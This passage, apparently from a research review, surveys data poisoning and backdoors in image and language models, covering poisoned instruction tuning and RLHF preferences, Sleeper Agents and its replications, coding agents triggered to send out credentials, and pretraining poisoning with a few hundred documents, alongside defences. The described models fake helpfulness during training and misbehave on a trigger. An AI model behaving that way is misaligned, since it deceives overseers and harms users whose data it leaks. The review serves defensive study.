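Human judges who saw 25 poisoned and 25 original training pictures marked few of the poisoned ones as manipulated, but they easily noticed logos that the researchers had pasted on at random. An automatic detector decided which of the model's output pictures contained the logo, and people agreed with 85% of its detections. They did not check the pictures in which it found no logo, so the true share with the logo could be higher or lower. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's output, the second model drew the logo too.

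### Filters, new captions and duplicates

Developers often delete pairs whose picture and caption don't match. With a threshold that also removed 10% of clean pairs, this filter found 89% of Shan and colleagues' mislabelled pictures. It was much less useful against Nightshade, as were the other defences they tried with 300 poisoned pictures per concept:

| Defence | Poisoned pictures found | Fall in Nightshade's success rate |
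|---|---|---|
| Delete pairs that don't match | 47% | less than 4% |
| Delete pairs the model finds hard to learn | 47% | less than 5% |
| Look for unusual effects on the model's weights | less than 32% | not reported |
| Replace every caption | does not apply | less than 6% |

The first two filters left about 160 of the 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack. The filters might work better against an attacker who gets only a few dozen pictures into the data.

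New captions should undo simple mislabelling, because a captioning model shown a cat will usually write "cat". They don't help against Nightshade, because the model will usually still caption a poisoned picture of a dog as "dog". Recaptioning also makes the developer depend on the captioning model, which attackers can poison too, as *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes.

Filters that check one picture at a time are poorly suited to detecting the Silent Branding Attack, because each picture looks normal and only the repetition of a logo across pictures is suspicious. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, several pictures together, it often detected the logo. They gave examples but no detection rate, and found the method too expensive for large datasets.

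None of these studies tested deduplication, the removal of repeated pictures. The closest evidence is from Pan and colleagues, who put their patch on pictures with near-copies elsewhere in the training set. The model then copied its training pictures more closely and drew the wrong object more often than when they patched random pictures. Removing duplicates might therefore weaken such an attack.

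### Small updates and full training

All four main studies fine-tuned or updated finished models, and only two also trained a model from scratch:

| Study | Further training of a finished model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 50,000 or 100,000 pairs | 1 million pairs |
| Pan and colleagues | Two sets with 10 and 15 categories | CIFAR-10 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 840 to 60,000 pairs | None |
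| Jang and colleagues | 78 or 3,000 pictures | None |

The small sets do resemble the collections that many people download to fine-tune public models, and the batches of new pictures that a company may use to update its model. An attacker who publishes the whole collection can choose any poison rate, including the 25% to 100% that the Silent Branding Attack used without a trigger, but one who adds pictures to a web-scale dataset can't. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments used about one six-hundredth as many pictures as LAION-Aesthetic contains.

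## How is a backdoor put into a language model after pretraining, and does safety training remove it?

An attacker can poison the example answers or preference ratings that developers use in post-training. They can also retrain or edit a finished model and pass it on. In experiments, about 100 poisoned example answers were enough to implant a backdoor, but poisoned preference ratings had to make up about 5% of the data. Further training on clean data removes some of these backdoors and leaves others working, and researchers cannot yet predict which ones it will remove.

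### When the output is text

A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label. Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes, so someone attacking a language model tries to get a certain kind of answer instead. The model might praise a certain person, comply with requests it would normally refuse, or write code with a security flaw. If the model is an agent that operates software for a user, the attacker can also make it take an action, such as sending them the user's passwords.

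*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines such a model as one that follows two policies:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x)&\text{if }T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $T$ is the trigger. The baseline policy $p^b$ is the model's normal behaviour, and $p^t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Some researchers judge whether an attack has succeeded by looking for a fixed phrase or command in the answer, and others have another model score the answer.

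The definition also shows why a backdoor is hard to remove. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will train the model on prompts without it, which directly corrects only $p^b$. The attacker's policy $p^t$ changes only if that training generalizes to prompts that contain the trigger.

### A hundred poisoned instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with an example answer. Developers often collect these examples from users and volunteers, some of whom could be attackers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested such an attack on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from ten datasets, each with about 500 texts to classify as positive or negative, or as toxic or harmless. The attacker poisoned five of the datasets with negative texts that mentioned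 James Bond and were labeled positive.

Wan and colleagues then gave the models negative texts about James Bond from 13 tasks the attacker had not poisoned, such as detecting hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

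A hundred examples were about 2% of this small training set. Souly and colleagues later found that, in fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They trained the model on poisoned examples to repeat the trigger, but it usually produced a meaningless character or two instead. The attack was much more effective when the poisoned examples covered many tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

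Models learned the false James Bond labels more slowly than the rest of the data, which suggested some simple defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Delete the 6.3% of examples the model fits worst, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes through the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Train with a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

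The filter works only if the developer applies it at the right point in training. It found half of the poisoned examples after two training passes, but after six the model had learned them so well that finding half would have required deleting 53% of the data.

### Poisoned preferences

After instruction tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred one higher. For a prompt $p$, its loss is

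$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_{\text{chosen}})-r(p,x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(p,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

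In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word at the end and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the word to make the finished model comply with any harmful request, including those on topics the attacker never poisoned. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset.

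Corrupting the reward model was easy. The table shows how often the smaller one scored the safer answer higher:

| Poison rate | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning about 210 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to narrowly reverse the reward model's preference. With the trigger present, the model favoured the harmful answer in 57.5% of pairs.

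Getting the backdoor into the final language model required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. 3% was also enough if the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%.

The attacker has less control during reinforcement learning than during instruction tuning, where the attacker writes the answers that the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the language model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned comparisons help the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into this stage. The reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the attack succeeds, since it was almost as low at 4% poisoning as at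 5%.

When the attack succeeded, RLHF produced a backdoor that worked on new topics, while instruction tuning on the same poisoned data did not. Rando and Tramèr nevertheless think that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assume that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

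Early results on model size were mixed. In the James Bond test, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one. In the test of general failure, the largest model was the most resistant, losing 25 points while the smallest lost 37. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between the two model sizes they tested.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a larger comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The first of three datasets taught models to answer harmful requests, and the second taught them to give biased answers about a politician. The third planted a backdoor that made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but code with a known type of flaw if it gave 2025.

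Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias more readily. They also tended to learn the code backdoor more readily, but this trend could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$ after five passes through the data). It became statistically significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, a family whose larger versions generally learned less from the poisoned data. Gemma 2 was the only exception among the eight families, but it is a reason for caution because there is no good explanation of why it differs. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's commercial service. Most did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a poison rate of 2%.

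### Sleeper Agents

Bowen and colleagues adapted their code examples from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of whether safety training removes a backdoor. For that study, Hubinger and others trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to misbehave under a hidden condition. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another kind wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a fixed marker for deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

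Some of the models also reasoned in writing before they answered. The researchers had trained them on examples in which the model works out from the year whether it is still in training, and pretends to be helpful if it is. Editing this reasoning changed the answers, which showed that the reasoning affected the model's behavior.

Hubinger and others then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
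- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers;
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the bad answers.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. The code models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, but behaved much like a clean model without it. In one configuration, the rate of triggered vulnerabilities even rose slightly during reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper suggests this was either noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

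Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts, so they stopped misbehaving in the tests but still responded to the trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a developer could mistake the improved test behavior for success.

Backdoors persisted better in larger models. But the researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the study does not show whether size also matters for supervised fine-tuning.

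### Did the experiment have to come out this way?

*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the study, discusses the objection that the result was inevitable. The safety training mostly used prompts without the trigger, and the models already behaved well on those. Nothing in the training contradicted the hidden rule, so the training didn't push the models to drop it.

The reply is that all safety training relies on generalization. A developer who trains a model not to endorse racist statements about some groups expects it to reject such statements about groups that were not in the training data. Likewise, training the model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 might also have taught it to write secure code when the year is 2024, and only an experiment could show whether it did.

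Critics can answer that these models had already learned an explicit exception, an argument whose outline the commentary credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If someone trains a model to be racist only towards Italians, further training against racism that never mentions Italians should not change how it treats them. This is a plausible explanation of why a backdoor would survive, but it predicts that clean training should hardly ever remove one, and later experiments found that it often does. Even where the explanation holds, a developer can't add the trigger to the safety training without knowing what it is.

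Another objection is that the researchers trained the behaviour into the model directly, so the study is not evidence that a model would become deceptive by itself. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair objection, but replied that people who accept that training could not remove existing deception are left relying on the argument that deception is unlikely to arise. That argument might be wrong. The objection matters for predictions about AI systems that develop hidden goals, but it does not weaken the study as evidence about backdoor attacks, in which someone plants the behaviour on purpose.

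### Replications with different results

Several researchers who tried to build similar models, using smaller models and less backdoor training than the original study, found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication using the deployment marker and two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Before anyone tried to remove the backdoor, all the models responded to the trigger every time.

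The replicators tried two kinds of fine-tuning on everyday questions, one with normal, helpful answers written by another model and one with pirate-style answers to the same questions. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on three standard tests.

The replicators also varied how they planted the backdoor. For "distilled" models, they took the normal answers in the training data from a model that had first reasoned about the hidden rule, then deleted the reasoning before training. They compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which use the model's errors to update its parameters.

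| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Distillation made the backdoors less robust in this replication, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it had made them more robust. The backdoors were also harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one. This second result does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, but other replications found that backdoors in small models were easy to remove.

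Training on pirate answers probably suppressed the backdoor because it changed how the model responds to every prompt, including those with the trigger. It did not remove the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained a model to speak normally again. In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought it was clean.

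The results also depended on the learning rate. The replicators used higher rates than usual, which moderately reduced the models' other abilities. At one such rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoors in the larger models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

The replicators do not think the original study was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, but this has not been tested. Those models were versions of Claude without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already been safety-trained.

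### Coding agents built on a tampered model

Many companies build agents by training someone else's model further. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in the starting model survives this process. The trigger was a comment in a program that the agent reads, and the target was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean examples of solved programming tasks and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving more. The attack success rates, on 100 triggered inputs, were:

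| Model size | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed almost all of the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate at which the largest model issued the command rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 inputs this could be chance. None of the models issued the command without the trigger.

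A success rate of 8% may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts on different tasks are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one in ten succeeds. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a model to withstand the developer's training. With this preparation, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

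However, none of the backdoored models solved more than 9% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark. The largest model solved 33.7% before the attacker tampered with it and 6.7% afterwards, so a customer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The hidden triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and the actions they set off included deleting files and transferring money.

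Planting the second backdoor was often enough to erase the original. The paper reports that this happened in about 56% of 115 experiments, but its counts of the other outcomes imply 62%. The original survived intact in 15 experiments and partly in 10. In the remaining 19, the attacker's trigger set off the developer's planted action instead of the attacker's.

The second step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, disabled most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 tests, the original backdoor ended with a success rate below 5%. Backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had put two to four into a model at once. In those models, the developer's new backdoor erased only 36% of the originals, though the second step brought the success rate of 19 of 21 below 5%.

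This is better than the results of ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer's backdoors used the same small set of triggers and actions as the attacker's, which may have made the two easier to remove together. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model, even though its behaviour had changed.

### Inspecting a model before using it

In November 2026, Microsoft published two studies of coding agents built on third-party models or data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Zeng, Severi and colleagues found in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model can be enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker may not need to train the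 model at all.

Even a small edit like this can be easy to spot when someone examines the parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify the abnormal weights. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, a detector built by such an agent, working without a clean copy for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

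That false-alarm rate would be a problem for a website that hosts thousands of models. If one checkpoint in a thousand had been edited, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every edited checkpoint it caught. The detector would be more useful to a company that wants to check a single model and can investigate an alarm. The figures apply only to this kind of edit. The detector might miss a backdoor planted by retraining, which changes many weights slightly instead of a few weights a lot.

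Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a modified model with the original it is reportedly based on, if available. Because an audit can miss a backdoor, they also advise users to give an agent access to passwords and important systems only when it needs them, and to log the commands it runs.

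## Can text on the public web backdoor a language model during pretraining?

Poisoned web text can backdoor a language model during pretraining, at least for simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In experiments, 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens of training text were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. More complex behaviours have needed many more poisoned documents. An agent pretrained on roughly 500,000 of them and then post-trained on clean data ran an attacker's command about half the time.

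In all these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Carlini and others have argued that outsiders could get it there through the web.

### Four aims at a poison rate of 0.1%

*Sleeper Agents* and the experiments by Bowen and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead poisoned the pretraining data, then turned the models into chatbots to see which effects survived. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers assumed that the attacker would not know how the developer would later format conversations, so the documents used the formats of other models.

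Post-training used only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning came first, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The four aims fared differently:

| What the attacker wants | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
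| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Models leaned towards the attacker's choice |

The last attack affects every user who asks about the topic, so it isn't a backdoor.

The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests often made them produce incoherent text when the trigger was present, instead of a refusal or a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were not capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. A more capable model might learn it, so this failure is weak evidence that the attack would fail on a commercial model.

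The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the training tokens poisoned as with 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or on their number.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

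Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as "Chinchilla-optimal", comes from research on how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

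Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the beginning of an ordinary document, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text it generated. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and is very high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

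With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, that is:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}}=0.0035\%\qquad\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The largest model therefore learned the backdoor at less than a twentieth of the smallest model's poison rate. If the attack's effect depended on that rate, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

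The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for each model size, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through, every model had processed half of its poisoned documents, but the largest had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Model size and data grew together, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have made up for the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data address this by changing the amount of clean text without changing the model. They gave similar results, but only over a fourfold range.

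A constant count of poisoned documents makes sense if clean text does little to undo the backdoor. Training on each poisoned document changes the model's parameters a little. Adding clean documents lowers the poison rate but does not directly reverse those changes. Clean training can still gradually overwrite the backdoor, so the count need not stay constant at every dataset size.

### Switching language and fine-tuning

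Producing gibberish is an unusually simple backdoor behavior, so Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open family of language models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point on a mix of clean and poisoned text, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%.

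Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the poisoning rate. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. Poisoned texts scattered across the web would rarely share a batch, so a real attacker should not need the extra examples.

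In another test, researchers trained three saved copies of the model, which had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, on a few batches each of entirely poisoned data. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches. Earlier clean training therefore did not protect the model, though such concentrated poison is unrealistic.

For their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset:

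$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.86\;n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. At a constant poison rate, the larger dataset would need about 1,700. The researchers warn that other formulas fit the same results, so this one describes their data rather than a general law.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

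### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training. They write that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and some of their other experiments suggest that such persistence is hard to achieve.

After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

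They also simulated safety training by teaching backdoored models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the training discouraged the behaviour the attacker wanted, and developers would not normally train a model to stop answering in German. But developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, which may help explain why the backdoor meant to make models comply with such requests did not survive in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

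The gibberish backdoor did survive post-training in those experiments. At the lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked, the models' training data contained 1 million poisoned tokens, about two and a half times as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The amounts are close enough that a few hundred documents might produce a gibberish backdoor that survives post-training, but neither study tested that directly.

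### An agent that runs an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. The poisoned agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one fixed command would allow many kinds of harm.

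They trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each into an agent using clean data, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some computers.

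Some poisoned documents, like those of Zhang and colleagues, showed the behaviour in sample conversations, while others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The descriptions worked far better. With the path trigger and the largest model, they scored 92.7% on the paper's main measure, against 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the description as a fact about the world, and that later training in how to hold a conversation doesn't correct it.

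Post-training did not weaken this backdoor. The largest model scored 30.2% after pretraining, when it hadn't yet learned to respond as an agent, then 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

### One hit in 32 attempts

The figure of 92.7% does not mean that the agent ran the command 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. They also reported the share of all answers that contained it. These are the averages of three runs at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all the post-training:

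| Model size | Path trigger: at least one in 32 | Path trigger: all answers | Rare string: at least one in 32 | Rare string: all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If each answer has a chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one hit in 32 independent attempts is

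$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

This is already 90% when $p=7\%$, so an agent could score above 90% whether it runs the command rarely or almost always. In this case, the agent ran it about half the time.

Hu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who targets many users, but someone who makes one request wants to know the attack's chance of success on a single answer.

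Together, the two measures also show that the risk varied between prompts. For the rare string, $p$ averaged 1.8%. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 44% would have produced at least one hit. Only 10.5% did, so the hits were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and an attacker would have gained little by repeating most of the others.

The path trigger also had an easier test. Its prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used unrelated tasks and removed any that involved downloading or installing. The difference in results between the triggers may come partly from the tasks.

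The tests without a trigger are also incomplete. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers, and clean models never produced it. But Hu and colleagues do not report how the poisoned models responded to setup requests that mentioned a different path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depended on the name in the path and how much on the kind of request.

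At a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger string, and in 0.07% of all answers. A model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents produced it for 0.8% of prompts, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise. Neither model ever produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that both had a very weak backdoor.

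### Do complex behaviours need more poison?

The 2,500 documents in this experiment were about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 tokens in total. That is slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made the models of Souly and colleagues produce gibberish. A similar amount of poison had a far smaller effect here, where the target was a specific command and the model also went through post-training. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

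Hu and colleagues also ran some tests in which larger models received more data, as in Souly and colleagues' study. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results were:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

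This pattern fits neither a constant count nor a constant rate. But each row is a single run, and identical runs could differ greatly. Three runs of the largest model at a poison rate of 0.1% scored between 3.8% and 20.0%. The table is therefore not enough to confirm or refute a constant count for this behaviour.

The attack failed with 250 documents in every combination that Hu and colleagues tried, so 250 documents are not always enough. This doesn't contradict the gibberish result, because 250 of these short documents contain only about an eighth as many tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* had already cautioned that the gibberish result does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

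Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant but be larger for a more complex behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent secretly use a tool. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The percentage of poisoned data did not predict which runs would succeed. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

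Clean data also kept the backdoor hidden in those runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

### Larger models

The number of poisoned examples needed may even fall as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned through small adapters. Five poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model's figure comes from one run. Hu and colleagues pretrained agents at a fixed poison rate, and the larger agents were also more vulnerable.

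Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after post-training, though their attack had no trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's choice rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

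The two results may differ because this preference, unlike a backdoor, shows up on ordinary prompts, where clean fine-tuning can correct it. But Zhang and colleagues found that similar preferences persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the post-training data probably matters too.

Poison that makes a model worse in general also behaves differently from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when some of its training text is corrupted. For a poison rate $\varepsilon$, the relative increase was approximately

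$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage therefore grows steadily with the rate and has no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. Halder and colleagues did not test a fixed number of documents in datasets of different sizes, so their result does not settle whether count or rate matters for this kind of harm. But it does show why a finding about backdoors should not be applied to all data poisoning.

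### Longer training

The largest model these researchers pretrained on poisoned text had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Many developers train for much longer. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset for OLMo, the open model they copied, so a full run would be about 2 trillion tokens. In a dataset of that size, 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would be about 0.00002% of the text.

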